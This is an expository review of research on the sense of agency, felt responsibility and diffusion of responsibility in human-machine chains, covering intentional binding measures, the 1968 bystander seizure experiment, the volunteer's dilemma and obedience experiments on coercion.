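# Diffusion of Responsibility and Reduced Sense of Agency When People Work in Chains with Machines

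## What sense of agency and felt responsibility are, and how they are measured

The sense of agency is the experience of causing events through one's own actions. People normally have it, without noticing, when they press a switch and see a lamp come on. Felt responsibility is how responsible people say they are for an outcome. Social psychologists have argued since the 1960s that people feel less responsible, and do less, when others share a task with them. More recently, neuroscientists and engineers have asked whether the same happens when some of the others are machines, such as autopilots, robots or software that gives advice. Some research communities measure how long the delay between a key press and the tone it produces seems to a person, some ask for a rating, and some count how often a person steps in to help. These measures are quite different, but it is easy to mistake a result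 about one for a result about another.

### One stopped payment

In an invented example, a model at a benefits office scores incoming claims and flags one as probable fraud. A clerk looks at the flag and clicks "confirm", a manager signs the day's list, and payment software stops the money overnight. The claim was honest, and a family misses its rent. This is a human-machine chain, a sequence in which people and automated components each contribute to one outcome.

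The clerk's causal contribution is a fact about the chain, whatever she thinks or feels. Her click made a difference if the money would have gone out had she refused to confirm, but not if the software blocks every flagged payment after two days regardless. Her sense of agency is what she experienced as she clicked, including any experience of stopping a payment by clicking. Her felt responsibility is how responsible she says she is when asked. Her conduct is what she did, including whether she opened the file, how long she read, and how often she overrules the model. Attributed responsibility is how much responsibility observers assign to her. These observers might be the family, a tribunal, or a few hundred people who read the story in a psychology study.

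Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A clerk who feels almost no responsibility may still check every file because her office audits her. Another may feel terrible about each confirmation but click anyway because forty files are waiting. Researchers sometimes define one of these things in terms of another, which blurs the distinction. *Social Agency as a continuum* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2020), a review of agency in social settings, describes the sense of agency as the experience of responsibility over voluntary actions and their effects. That definition causes no trouble when someone turns on a lamp, but in the benefits office the manager can feel responsible for a click he never made, and the clerk can vividly experience having clicked and still regard the whole affair as someone else's doing.

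Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each person feels less responsible, or is less ready to act, because others could also act or share in the outcome. Identifying it requires a comparison. If the clerk rates her responsibility at 40 out of 100, we can't tell whether diffusion has occurred without knowing how she would have rated it had she decided alone. The definition covers both a feeling and a behaviour, which experiments must demonstrate separately.

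A lower rating isn't accurate merely because there were four contributors, since causal contributions don't divide into shares. If the software needs both the clerk's confirmation and the manager's signature, a refusal by either would have stopped the payment, so the outcome depended fully on each of them.

The psychologist Albert Bandura, who studied how people do harm without condemning themselves, distinguished diffusion of responsibility from displacement, in which people assign responsibility to whoever gave them the order or advice. A clerk who thinks "the manager looks at these too" is diffusing responsibility, while one who thinks "the rule is that I confirm what the model flags" is displacing it. Diffusion requires other contributors, though none of them needs authority, whereas displacement requires only one other party who can tell the clerk what to do or believe. Whether software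 can be that party is an empirical question.

Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. For example, the clerk reads two documents instead of six because the manager will look as well. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the system fails to flag. The two can look identical to an observer because the clerk skims the file in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove the manager and see whether she reads more, then do the same with the model.

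An overseer is a person assigned to monitor, approve, correct or stop an automated system, as the clerk is. When an order goes down a chain, the commander decides on it, the intermediary passes it on, and the executant (a person or a machine) carries it out. If the head of the office decides to stop the payment and the manager relays the decision, the payment software is the executant.

### How the experience of control arises

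The sense of agency is hard to study because people barely notice it. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, calls it phenomenologically thin because people who act are only minimally aware of being the ones who act, whereas what they see is vivid and stable. According to most theories, the experience arises from several cues.

Some of the cues to agency, such as choice and prediction, come before the effect. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, cite earlier work in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they had more options. When the motor system sends the command to move the hand, it also predicts the movement's effect. People experience the effect as their own when the sensory feedback matches this prediction, and a mismatch weakens that experience.

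Other cues come after the action, when a person can compare the outcome with what they have just done and infer a causal link. Silver and colleagues treat prediction and after-the-fact inference as two routes to the same experience. As Dewey and Knoblich (2014) summarise in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, people more often credit somebody else with an effect of their own when it comes late, turns up in the wrong place or differs from what they have learned to expect. People may also make the opposite error and claim authorship of an outcome they never intended, if something has just brought it to mind.

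The clerk has nearly every cue for the click itself, because she moved her finger and the screen changed at once. She has hardly any for the missing rent, which happens days later, in a household she will never see, after two further steps by others. If the model's flag leaves her only one answer she could easily defend, the cue from choosing is weak as well. So the theory gives some reason to expect a weak sense of agency over remote outcomes in any long chain, with or without a machine, and experiments on machines have to show an effect beyond that.

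Matthis Synofzik and colleagues proposed in 2008 that the sense of agency has levels. The feeling of agency is a background sense of authorship, without reflection or concepts. The judgement of agency is an explicit verdict, "I did that", which a person reaches by weighing context and beliefs. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, add that people mostly notice the feeling when it fails, as when a familiar button does nothing. Silver and colleagues describe a further, evaluative component, in which a person compares the action with social norms and feels morally responsible for it.

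On this scheme, the clerk may feel agency only over the click. Her judgement of agency can extend to the rent if she stops to think that she confirmed the flag and that confirmed flags stop payments. Felt responsibility is closer to the judgement and the evaluation than to the feeling, but the most popular laboratory index of agency is meant to measure the feeling.

### Asking people and timing them

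An explicit measure is a direct rating by the participant. Le and colleagues used a slider from 1 ("No Control") to 100 ("Full Control"). Dewey and Knoblich asked people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that their key presses had produced the tones. Neither question contains the word "responsible". A person can be certain they caused something, feel little control over it, and deny responsibility for it, so what a rating measures depends on the wording of the question. Ratings are also biased because people overestimate their own agency, and when two people act together, "how much was it you?" may have no clear answer.

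An implicit measure gauges the sense of agency through another judgement, usually of how much time passed. The standard one is intentional binding (also called temporal binding), the perceived shortening of the interval between a voluntary action and its effect. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) introduced it in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, using a rotating clock.

Nine volunteers watched a clock hand on a screen that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In one block of trials, they pressed a key whenever they liked. The hand stopped at least a second and a half later, and they reported where it had been when they pressed. In another block, they heard a tone they had not caused and reported its time in the same way. These blocks gave the baseline error for judging each event on its own. In the paired blocks, each press produced a tone 250 milliseconds later, and participants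 judged the time of the press in some blocks and the time of the tone in others. Subtracting the baseline error from the error in the paired blocks gives the shift in judged time that the pairing produced.

For comparison, Haggard and colleagues caused involuntary hand twitches using transcranial magnetic stimulation, a magnetic pulse through the skull, over the part of the brain that controls the hand. The tone followed the twitch. In a sham condition, they gave the pulse over a different area, where it made an audible click but no movement.

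| First event | Shift in its judged time | Shift in the tone's judged time |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later |
| Sham pulse (click only) | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier |

Relative to baseline, the perceived gap between a voluntary press and its tone shrank by 61 milliseconds, about a quarter of the actual gap. The perceived gap between an involuntary twitch and the tone after it grew by 58 milliseconds. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the nervous system has a specific mechanism that binds intentional actions to their effects.

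In a second experiment, twelve other students pressed the key and heard the tone after 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, they judged the tone to be 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds earlier than it was, respectively. When the delays came in random order, they judged it 32 milliseconds early at the shortest delay and not early at the longer ones. On these figures, binding requires an effect that follows quickly and predictably, unlike a payment that stops overnight.

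Participants have to keep their eyes on the clock, so they can't also watch a robot or a co-worker's screen. Researchers who study shared tasks therefore mostly use one of two simpler methods. In interval estimation, the participant estimates the gap between action and effect in milliseconds. In interval reproduction, the participant holds down a key for as long as the gap seemed to last. According to Didion and colleagues, both methods are quicker to run than the clock and suit complicated tasks, but they measure only the whole interval, so they can't show whether the perceived time of the action shifted, that of the effect, or both.

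The results also depend on the method. Dewey and Knoblich used reproduction with delays of 200, 400 and 1,200 milliseconds and found more binding at longer delays, the opposite of the clock result. They cite other work that reports binding across up to four seconds.

In an invented example, a participant presses a key, hears a tone 600 milliseconds later, and then reproduces the interval. On control trials, she only listens to two tones 600 milliseconds apart, and on average she reproduces that interval as 590 milliseconds. After pressing the key, she reproduces the interval as 490 milliseconds when she works alone and 550 when an automated partner could have pressed the key instead. Binding is the control figure minus each of these, so it is 100 milliseconds when she works alone and 40 with the partner. Researchers treat a shorter reproduction as a stronger sense of agency, so they would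 report that the partner reduced her sense of agency.

Her raw error when alone was 110 milliseconds (600 minus 490), but 10 of those would have occurred without any action, so the binding was 100 milliseconds. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) warns against papers that report the raw error as if it were binding. It also points out that researchers often mistakenly conclude that two conditions differ because an effect is statistically significant in one and not in the other. They need to test the difference between the two effects directly, here 100 against 40 milliseconds.

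The participant never answered a question about control or responsibility. Any claims about them in the conclusion depend on the assumption that binding tracks agency.

### What binding measures

That assumption has been questioned for over a decade, mainly because of a confound. When someone presses a key and a tone follows, the press is intentional and also causes the tone. When someone listens to two tones in a row, there is no intention and no apparent cause, so a difference between the two conditions could come from intention or from causation.

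Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, used a machine to try to separate intention from causation. Participants had to press a button at the exact moment they expected a light to flash. In one condition, an earlier light signaled the flash. In another, the participant triggered the flash by pressing a second button. In the third, a free-standing machine with a lever pressed the second button. An experimenter operated the machine with a remote control hidden in his pocket, and none of the participants noticed. If binding requires intention, only the participant's own press of the second button should make them expect the flash earlier.

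Participants predicted the event earlier after either press than after the signal light. In the first experiment, with 46 people, predictions were on average 6 milliseconds late after the light, 27 early after the participant's own press and 36 early after the machine's. A second experiment with 40 people gave the same ordering, and the two kinds of press did not differ reliably in either experiment. Buehner concluded that "intentional binding" is a misnomer for a general effect of perceived causation. Because he measured anticipation of a coming event, not judgment of a past interval, the result may not apply to the clock method. In 2015 he returned to that method and had a machine push down the key in place of the magnetic twitch. Binding was weaker than for voluntary presses but still present.

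This finding is a problem for research on human-machine chains. If the movement of a lever that moves by itself binds to its effect about as strongly as a finger movement does, binding alone can't distinguish "I did it" from "the machine did it".

Other studies also question whether binding depends on intentional action. Le and colleagues cite work by Kirsch and colleagues (2019) that found binding in chains of events that contained causes but no intentional action. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, used virtual reality to match what participants saw when they made a movement themselves and when they did not, and found similar binding in both cases. Gutzeit and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding Merely A Procedural Confound*, argue that procedural flaws may explain why binding appears stronger for intentional actions. Kong and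 colleagues (2024) state their conclusion in their title, *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to replicate the virtual-reality study and found opposing evidence. There was more compression when participants acted than when they were passive, both when each interval had its own block of trials and in a conceptual replication. A direct replication also failed to reproduce the original findings. They interpret these results as support for the view that intention, rather than causality, drives binding. The failed replication is good reason to stop relying on the virtual-reality study, but it does not affect the evidence from Buehner's machine or Kirsch's event chains.

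*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies that used the rotating clock, is the largest body of evidence on the question. On average, the shift in the action's perceived time towards the effect was modest, and the shift in the effect's perceived time towards the action was large. The effect's shift also varied with the sense through which people perceived the effect, the length of the delay, and whether the outcome was good or bad. Both shifts were larger for more voluntary actions, which makes it unlikely that volition plays no part in binding. But the meta-analysis includes only published studies, and averaging can't correct comparisons in which the less voluntary condition was also less clearly causal or less predictable, which is the flaw critics identify.

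In their meta-analysis *Feeling in control when things go well*, Mariano, Devoto and Zapparoli (2025) found stronger implicit agency for good outcomes than for bad ones, but the pattern reversed in some contexts where the outcome was morally charged or physically unpleasant. Nearly every experiment on responsibility uses such outcomes. A change in binding after a harmful act might therefore reflect the harm rather than the person's role. To attribute the change to the role, a study needs a condition with equal harm and a different role.

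Dewey and Knoblich tested whether binding correlates with people's ratings of their own agency. Seventy-eight people rated their agency and did two tasks, a reproduction task to measure binding and another to measure sensory attenuation, the tendency to hear a tone as quieter when one has caused it. Binding was clear, but people with stronger binding did not give higher ratings, and the two implicit measures did not correlate with each other. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized correlation. However, every press in the operant blocks produced a tone, so participants had little to be unsure about. If their ratings bunched near the top of the scale as a result, those ratings could not have correlated strongly with anything.

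Later work still suggests that the gap between ratings and binding is real. In the experiments of *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* (2019), the two measures responded to some of the same manipulations in the same way, but no correlation between them was significant. Moore, Middleton and colleagues found a dissociation between them in a task where actions only sometimes produced their outcomes (*Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, 2012). Le and colleagues found that the two measures moved in opposite directions when people worked with a virtual partner.

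Binding is also a poor measure for individuals, and can't be used to find out which person feels in control. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 participants in a pilot study, and 11 of 20 in a public dataset, had average shifts for the action or the effect in the wrong direction, although the group averages showed the usual pattern.

Binding is reasonable evidence of how strongly people perceive an action to be causally linked to what follows it, and volition probably contributes to that perception. Its value as evidence about responsibility is disputed. If binding drops when a person acts on an order or shares a task with a machine, that person probably perceives a weaker causal link between the act and its outcome. Researchers have to ask people whether they also feel less responsible. They have to count what people do to learn whether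 they check less, intervene less or cause more harm.

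## Bystanders to an emergency: the seizure experiment of 1968

The best-known evidence for diffusion of responsibility comes from an experiment that timed how quickly people fetched help for a stranger. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) staged an epileptic seizure over an intercom. Each student who heard it believed they were listening alone, with one other person, or with four others.

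In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in a residential part of New York. The *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched for more than half an hour without phoning the police. Commentators blamed moral decay and city life. The story gave Darley and Latané the idea for their experiment, and they thought the number of witnesses might itself explain why nobody acted.

The story was seriously misleading. Barleben and O'Mahony write in *Bystander Effect* that it is unclear whether any neighbour heard her cries and failed to alert the authorities, citing a 2007 re-examination of the case by Manning, Levine and Collins. *The Bystander Effect*, a Psychology Notes HQ study guide that cites the same work, adds that many witnesses heard only brief sounds, far fewer than 38 clearly saw the attack, and at least one person called the police. So the murder is a poor example of the bystander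 effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present. The experiment doesn't depend on the story, though, because Darley and Latané controlled what each witness heard.

### A seizure over the intercom

The participants were 72 psychology students at New York University, 59 of them women. Each sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, expecting to discuss the personal problems of college life. The experimenter explained that separate rooms would spare everyone embarrassment and that he would not listen in. The separate rooms actually let him play recorded voices in place of other students, and his promise not to listen removed the one person obviously in charge. A switching device kept only one microphone on at a time, so during someone else's turn a student could not speak to the others or find out what they were doing.

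The first voice was a recording of a young man, who mentioned with some embarrassment that he was prone to seizures when he studied hard. Any other recorded voices followed, and the real participant spoke last. On his second turn, the man started calmly, grew louder and less coherent, asked for help, choked and went quiet. Darley and Latané measured the time from the start of the seizure until the participant left her room, and they ended the session after six minutes if she had not come out.

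The main comparison was among 52 women:

| Believed bystanders, counting the participant | Participants | Reported before the victim's microphone cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every woman who thought she was the only witness eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who thought there were four other witnesses ever did. Nobody who had stayed in her room for three minutes came out later. Participants who thought there were four other witnesses were reliably slower to report the seizure than the rest. The difference in speed between one bystander and two was not statistically significant, so the evidence that adding one other person slows reporting is weaker than the evidence for adding four.

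The other voice had no detectable effect on helping, whether it belonged to a woman, a man or a premedical student who had worked in emergency wards, although only five participants heard the premedical student. Men were no quicker to help than women. Scores on scales of authoritarianism, alienation and social responsibility did not predict who would help quickly.

Placing participants in separate rooms let the experiment test diffusion of responsibility apart from other effects of being in a group. Someone who smells smoke in a waiting room and sees four other people calmly reading may conclude that nothing is wrong, or she may be afraid of looking foolish in front of them. Neither reaction involves sharing responsibility. Even a person who felt wholly responsible for everyone's safety would stay in her seat if she was convinced there was no fire. Participants in the seizure experiment could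 neither see other students nor be seen by them. They heard the same seizure over the intercom in every condition, so the differences between conditions must come from their beliefs about who else could hear it.

Those beliefs could still affect helping in more than one way. Darley and Latané pointed out beforehand that bystanders share both the responsibility for helping and the blame for not helping. They added that a bystander who can't see the others may assume that one has already gone for help. A student could make this assumption while still feeling fully responsible for the man. Separating the participants prevented them from copying one another, but it also made the assumption harder to check. Two people who separately check the same automated system are in a similar position, and later experiments measure how much effort each puts in.

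Darley and Latané report in their summary that the presence of others reduced feelings of personal responsibility. But they give no ratings of felt responsibility, and the answers to the questions they did ask offer little support for the claim. After the session, participants ticked the thoughts that had crossed their minds during the seizure. Of 65 people, 26 had not known exactly what was happening, 20 had suspected a fake and 18 had not known what to do. These answers did not differ significantly between conditions. Participants in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did.

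On average, believing that others could also hear the seizure clearly had made a difference. People may not know why they hesitate. Darley and Latané also considered the possibility that participants were ashamed to admit their reasons, or that their memories had blurred, since by then they had learned that the seizure was staged. Those who never reported it did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these participants were still undecided about helping, rather than having decided against it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people are less likely to help when they believe others are present, but Darley and Latané inferred the explanation that they feel less responsible.

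### The victim's chance of help

The person having the seizure needs only one of the bystanders to act. If each of *n* bystanders helps independently with probability *P*, all of them fail to help with probability (1 − *P*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the shares who reported before the microphone cut off, this gives:

- one bystander: 85%
- two bystanders: 1 − 0.38² = 86%
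- five bystanders: 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84%

With five bystanders instead of one, each was almost two thirds less likely to help, but the victim's chance of getting help stayed about the same. A single bystander who is 85% likely to help would be better for the victim only if each of the five were less than about 32% likely to help.

These groups are hypothetical, since each session had only one real bystander. Independence is a reasonable assumption for people shut in separate rooms, but the near-perfect match is partly luck, because the 31% is only 4 people out of 13. One more report would have raised the figure for five bystanders to 91%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 73%.

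Darley and Latané used the same formula to calculate how the victim's chance of getting help changed over time. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone had helped was about 50% with one bystander and zero with five. After the first minute, it was high for every group size. If we use the 62% who ever reported the seizure, the formula gives a victim with five bystanders a 99% chance of help within the six minutes. Diffusion in this experiment therefore delayed help more than it prevented it, though the delay could still be fatal in an emergency where the victim needs help within the first minute.

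Latané and Steve Nida pooled the research in 1981. According to Barleben and O'Mahony's summary, people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons, with about 75% helping when alone and fewer than 53% in groups. Latané and Nida also estimated how likely the victim was to get help from anyone, and concluded that a victim generally does better with a single witness.

Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, found a small averaging error in that work. Where bystanders knew of one another but were separated, as in the seizure experiment, the corrected chance of help was 82% with one bystander and 89% with a group. Unlike the original difference, this one is statistically significant. The chance of help also tended to rise with group size.

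Results differed when bystanders could see or talk to one another. In studies with groups of real participants, the victim got help in 61% of cases with one bystander, 51% with two, 49% with three and 58% with five. Latané and Nida had combined all groups of two or more and found that they helped less often than single bystanders. Stalder instead correlated the chance of help with group size and found almost no relationship. He notes that statisticians advise against merging different group sizes, and suggests that diffusion alone may be too weak to cancel the advantage of having more potential helpers. When bystanders can watch one another, they may also copy each other's inaction or worry about being judged.

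I find this persuasive only up to a point, some readers might object, because the studies differed in more than whether people could communicate.

The figures for separated groups also come from the formula above, because each of those groups had only one real participant. Stalder found some support outside the laboratory set-up in three studies of requests for help sent by email or over the internet, two of which used real groups. As the number of recipients grew, each person became less likely to reply, but the sender became more likely to get at least one reply.

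### The volunteer's dilemma

People can become less ready to act without feeling any less responsible. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed a game in which each of *N* players receives a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. The players choose without knowing what the others will do.

A player does best to volunteer if nobody else will, and to abstain otherwise. Ideally exactly one person volunteers, but as Diekmann (1993) notes, a group usually can't arrange this without coordination. If the players can't settle who should volunteer, the natural solution is one in which each abstains with the same probability *q*.

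For that to be an equilibrium, acting and abstaining must be equally good, since a player who preferred one of them would always choose it. Acting yields *b* − *c* for certain. Abstaining yields *b* unless all the other *N* − 1 players abstain too, so it is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average. Setting the two equal gives *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, and so:

- each person abstains with probability *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1))
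- nobody acts with probability *q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1))

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows:

| People | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

A person alone always acts, because *b* − *c* is greater than zero. In a group of ten, the same person acts about one time in six. She cares about the outcome as much as before, and *b* and *c* are unchanged, but her action is less likely to be the one that makes the difference.

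The game's predictions can come close to the seizure results. With *c*/*b* at 0.3, each bystander would act with a probability of 100% when alone, 70% in a group of two and 26% in a group of five. Darley and Latané observed 85%, 62% and 31% in small samples. We therefore can't determine from the individual figures whether participants felt less responsible or had reason to expect that someone else would help.

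The game is less accurate about whether the victim gets help. In equilibrium, the chance that nobody acts rises with group size, and Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that this holds even when several people may volunteer but only one has to act. In Stalder's figures for separated bystanders, that chance falls as groups grow. One possible reason is that real people are not all alike, whereas in the simple game they are. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, adds some aversion to ambiguity to the game. The chance that somebody acts may then fall with size in small groups, but it reaches certainty in larger ones, where some people always volunteer and others never do.

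Researchers have to ask people to find out whether their feelings change as well. In the Spanish study *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* (2024), 806 participants considered a scenario of partner violence in which they were the only witness, and 752 considered one in which they were one of several. The average rating of the bystander's responsibility was slightly lower with several witnesses (5.14 against 5.45), but willingness to help the victim, call the police or confront the attacker did not differ significantly. The number of witnesses accounted for only about 1% of the variation in responsibility ratings. Participants also judged the violence slightly less severe when there were more witnesses, so they may have seen less responsibility partly because they saw less need for help.

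### Danger, and what street cameras recorded

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effects from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. If 75% of people help when alone, roughly 61% would help when others are present.

The effect varied a good deal around this average. It was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, when the perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were not strangers, and when they were real participants instead of passive actors or people who were only virtually present. The recorded listeners in the seizure experiment were only virtually present, so its design favored a large effect. All these bystanders were people or recordings of people, and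 a robot that shares a task may or may not have a similar influence.

In an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues, reported in The Psychologist, the presence of another person reduced helping much less when the danger was greater. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who sat with another person. When he was large and strong, the figures were 44% and 40%.

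Fischer and colleagues argue that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, become more aroused and so help more. That fits the rise in helping from 6% to 40% among people who had company, but it doesn't explain why people who were alone helped no more often in the dangerous version, unless the greater risk to themselves cancelled out the greater urgency. A second person may also be more useful when the attacker is frightening, because the two can face him together. The meta-analysis also found that bystanders could weaken the bystander effect by offering physical support.

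The bystander effect sometimes reverses. Fischer and Greitemeyer (2013), in *The Positive Bystander Effect*, staged a bicycle theft and found that when people expected bad consequences for themselves, an additional passive bystander made them more likely to intervene. The effect also depends on who the bystanders are, not just how many are present. Barleben and O'Mahony describe work by Levine and Crowther in which women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they were more likely to intervene when among other women and less likely when among men.

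Researchers can't expose participants to real violence, so *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) analysed city camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious assaults. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, though on average fewer than 4 of the roughly 16 bystanders present did. The odds that someone would intervene were 10% higher for each additional bystander. The rate of intervention did not differ significantly between the three cities.

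The definition of intervention was broad and included calming gestures and consoling the victim, but the recordings had no sound, so the coders missed anyone who only shouted or threatened to call the police. Most of the cameras covered entertainment and business districts, where many bystanders may have been drinking. Earlier studies of real violence had found much lower rates of intervention. In one set of official case files, bystanders mediated in 10.8% of disputes. Philpot and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of reconstructing a chaotic scene from files or memory.

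*Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?* analyzed 80 filmed conflicts and found that bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene when danger was present.

These bystanders could see one another, and the emergency was usually obvious, so the footage is a poor test of how isolated people respond to an ambiguous problem. Philpot and colleagues also did not compare the bystanders with people who witnessed similar conflicts alone. Each bystander may well have been less ready to step in than they would have been alone, even though at least one of them usually helped the victim.

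## Acting on orders: the coercion experiments

Someone acting on an order can shift responsibility onto whoever gave it, whereas a bystander can leave it to other people who might help. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who asked volunteers in the early 1960s to give another man electric shocks for wrong answers. Milgram did not tell them that the man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. An experimenter instructed the volunteers to continue as the supposed voltage rose, and 65% obeyed to the end.

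Milgram proposed that obedient people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes, no longer responsible for their actions. The name is confusing because people in this state have a weak sense of agency. Milgram inferred the state mainly from what people did and said. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* that nobody had systematically studied what it feels like to obey such orders, and that people who have just hurt someone have an obvious reason to say they were not in control.

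The social psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a rival account called engaged followership. They argue that participants identify either with the experimenter and his scientific project or with the man receiving the shocks. Those who side with the experimenter continue because they think the work is worthwhile, and the others refuse. Across versions of Milgram's experiment, stronger identification with the experimenter went with more shocks. Critics reply that this account portrays obedient people as committed and untroubled, whereas many of Milgram's participants were visibly distressed.

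Some findings about obedience fit both accounts. Milgram's participants disobeyed much more often when the experimenter gave his orders by phone, but distance could weaken either his authority or their attachment to his project. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) varied the participant's role. Teaching the learner might make participants feel less like instruments, or it might give them a reason to take the learner's side.

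The accounts differ more clearly about how it feels to act on orders. If Milgram was right, people should feel less agency when they do so. Engaged followers have no particular reason to feel less agency, because they believe in what they are doing.

### Real harm for small sums

Caspar and colleagues tested Milgram's claim with real harm. Sixty women, working in pairs, took turns as "agent" and "victim". In one group, the agent could press a key to take 5 pence from the other woman. In a smaller group, she could earn 5 pence by giving the other woman a painful electric shock to the hand. In both groups, a tone followed the key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated the delay.

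In the free-choice block, the agent decided on each of 60 trials whether to do harm, while the experimenter looked elsewhere. In the next block, the experimenter stood beside her and told her on each trial whether to do it. The researchers call this "coercion", although it involved no threats. Two control blocks involved no harm. In one, the agent pressed a key whenever she liked, and in the other, the experimenter pushed her finger down.

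Across 58 women, the average estimate was 370 milliseconds under free choice and 437 under orders, a large effect (partial eta squared of 0.31, meaning that the condition accounted for about 31% of the variation left after the other factors in the analysis). The longer estimate under orders indicates weaker binding. The effect did not depend on the type of harm. Nor did it depend reliably on whether the agent had just done any harm, so an order to leave the victim alone seems to have had much the same effect as an order to shock her.

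A second experiment, with 20 women and only shocks, gave similar estimates: 366 milliseconds under free choice and about 425 under orders. This time Caspar and colleagues also asked the women how responsible they had felt:

| Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Free choice | 87% |
| Own key press, no harm at stake | 56% |
| Orders | 35% |
| Experimenter moved the finger | 18% |

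The drop from free choice to orders was more than two standard deviations, far larger than the change in binding. The auditory N1, a brain response that peaks roughly a tenth of a second after a sound, was also weaker under orders. Scalp electrodes recorded an average N1 to the tone of 10.7 microvolts under free choice and 8.2 under orders. Caspar and colleagues interpret this difference as reduced processing of the outcome.

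"Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain" suggests that people who obey orders may experience their actions as closer to passive movements than to fully voluntary ones. The main evidence is that time estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those in the passive block, where the experimenter moved the participant's finger. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two experiences were alike. The women rated themselves about twice as responsible for obeying as for having a finger pushed. The N1, an early brain response to the tone, was also weaker under orders than in the passive block, possibly because an experimenter who stands next to a participant and talks to her distracts her from the tone.

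The order of the blocks is another weakness. Free choice always came first, so that the orders could not influence the free choices. If people's estimates lengthened over the session for some other reason, such as tiredness, the increase would look like an effect of orders.

### Later tests

In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) varied the order of the blocks and had another participant give the commands. Participants who received commands again made longer estimates, and their felt responsibility fell from 89% to 41%. A follow-up experiment ruled out the extra instruction heard before each key press as the cause of the longer estimates.

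A Utrecht group, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), independently repeated the money version over the internet in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*. They used a pretend victim, so participants had no previous agent to retaliate against. Half the participants began with free choice and half with orders. The experimenter left the online meeting, and a recorded voice told participants "Take the money!" or "Do not take the money!" Participants again estimated longer intervals under orders, whichever block came first. On a nine-point scale, they rated their autonomy at 6.0 under free choice and 2.5 under orders. Akyüz and colleagues did not ask whether participants believed the victim was real.

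Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, moved the shock task into a brain scanner. The agent lay in the scanner, watched the victim's hand on a video link and heard recorded instructions, while the experimenter sat next door with the victim. Pairs then swapped roles, and the second agent did the task outside the scanner. Orders had no average effect on binding inside the scanner and only a small effect outside it.

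| Experiment | Agents analysed | Source of the orders | Change in estimate under orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues (2016), first | 58 | Experimenter beside the agent | 67 ms longer |
| Caspar and colleagues (2016), second | 20 | Experimenter beside the agent | 58 ms longer |
| Caspar and colleagues (2018) | 35 | Another participant beside the agent | 50 ms longer |
| Akyüz and colleagues (2024) | 42 | Recorded voice, online | 21 ms longer |
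| Caspar and colleagues (2021), outside the scanner | 25 | Same task as in the scanner | 16 ms longer |
| Caspar and colleagues (2021), in the scanner | 25 | Recorded voice, experimenter next door | 1 ms shorter |

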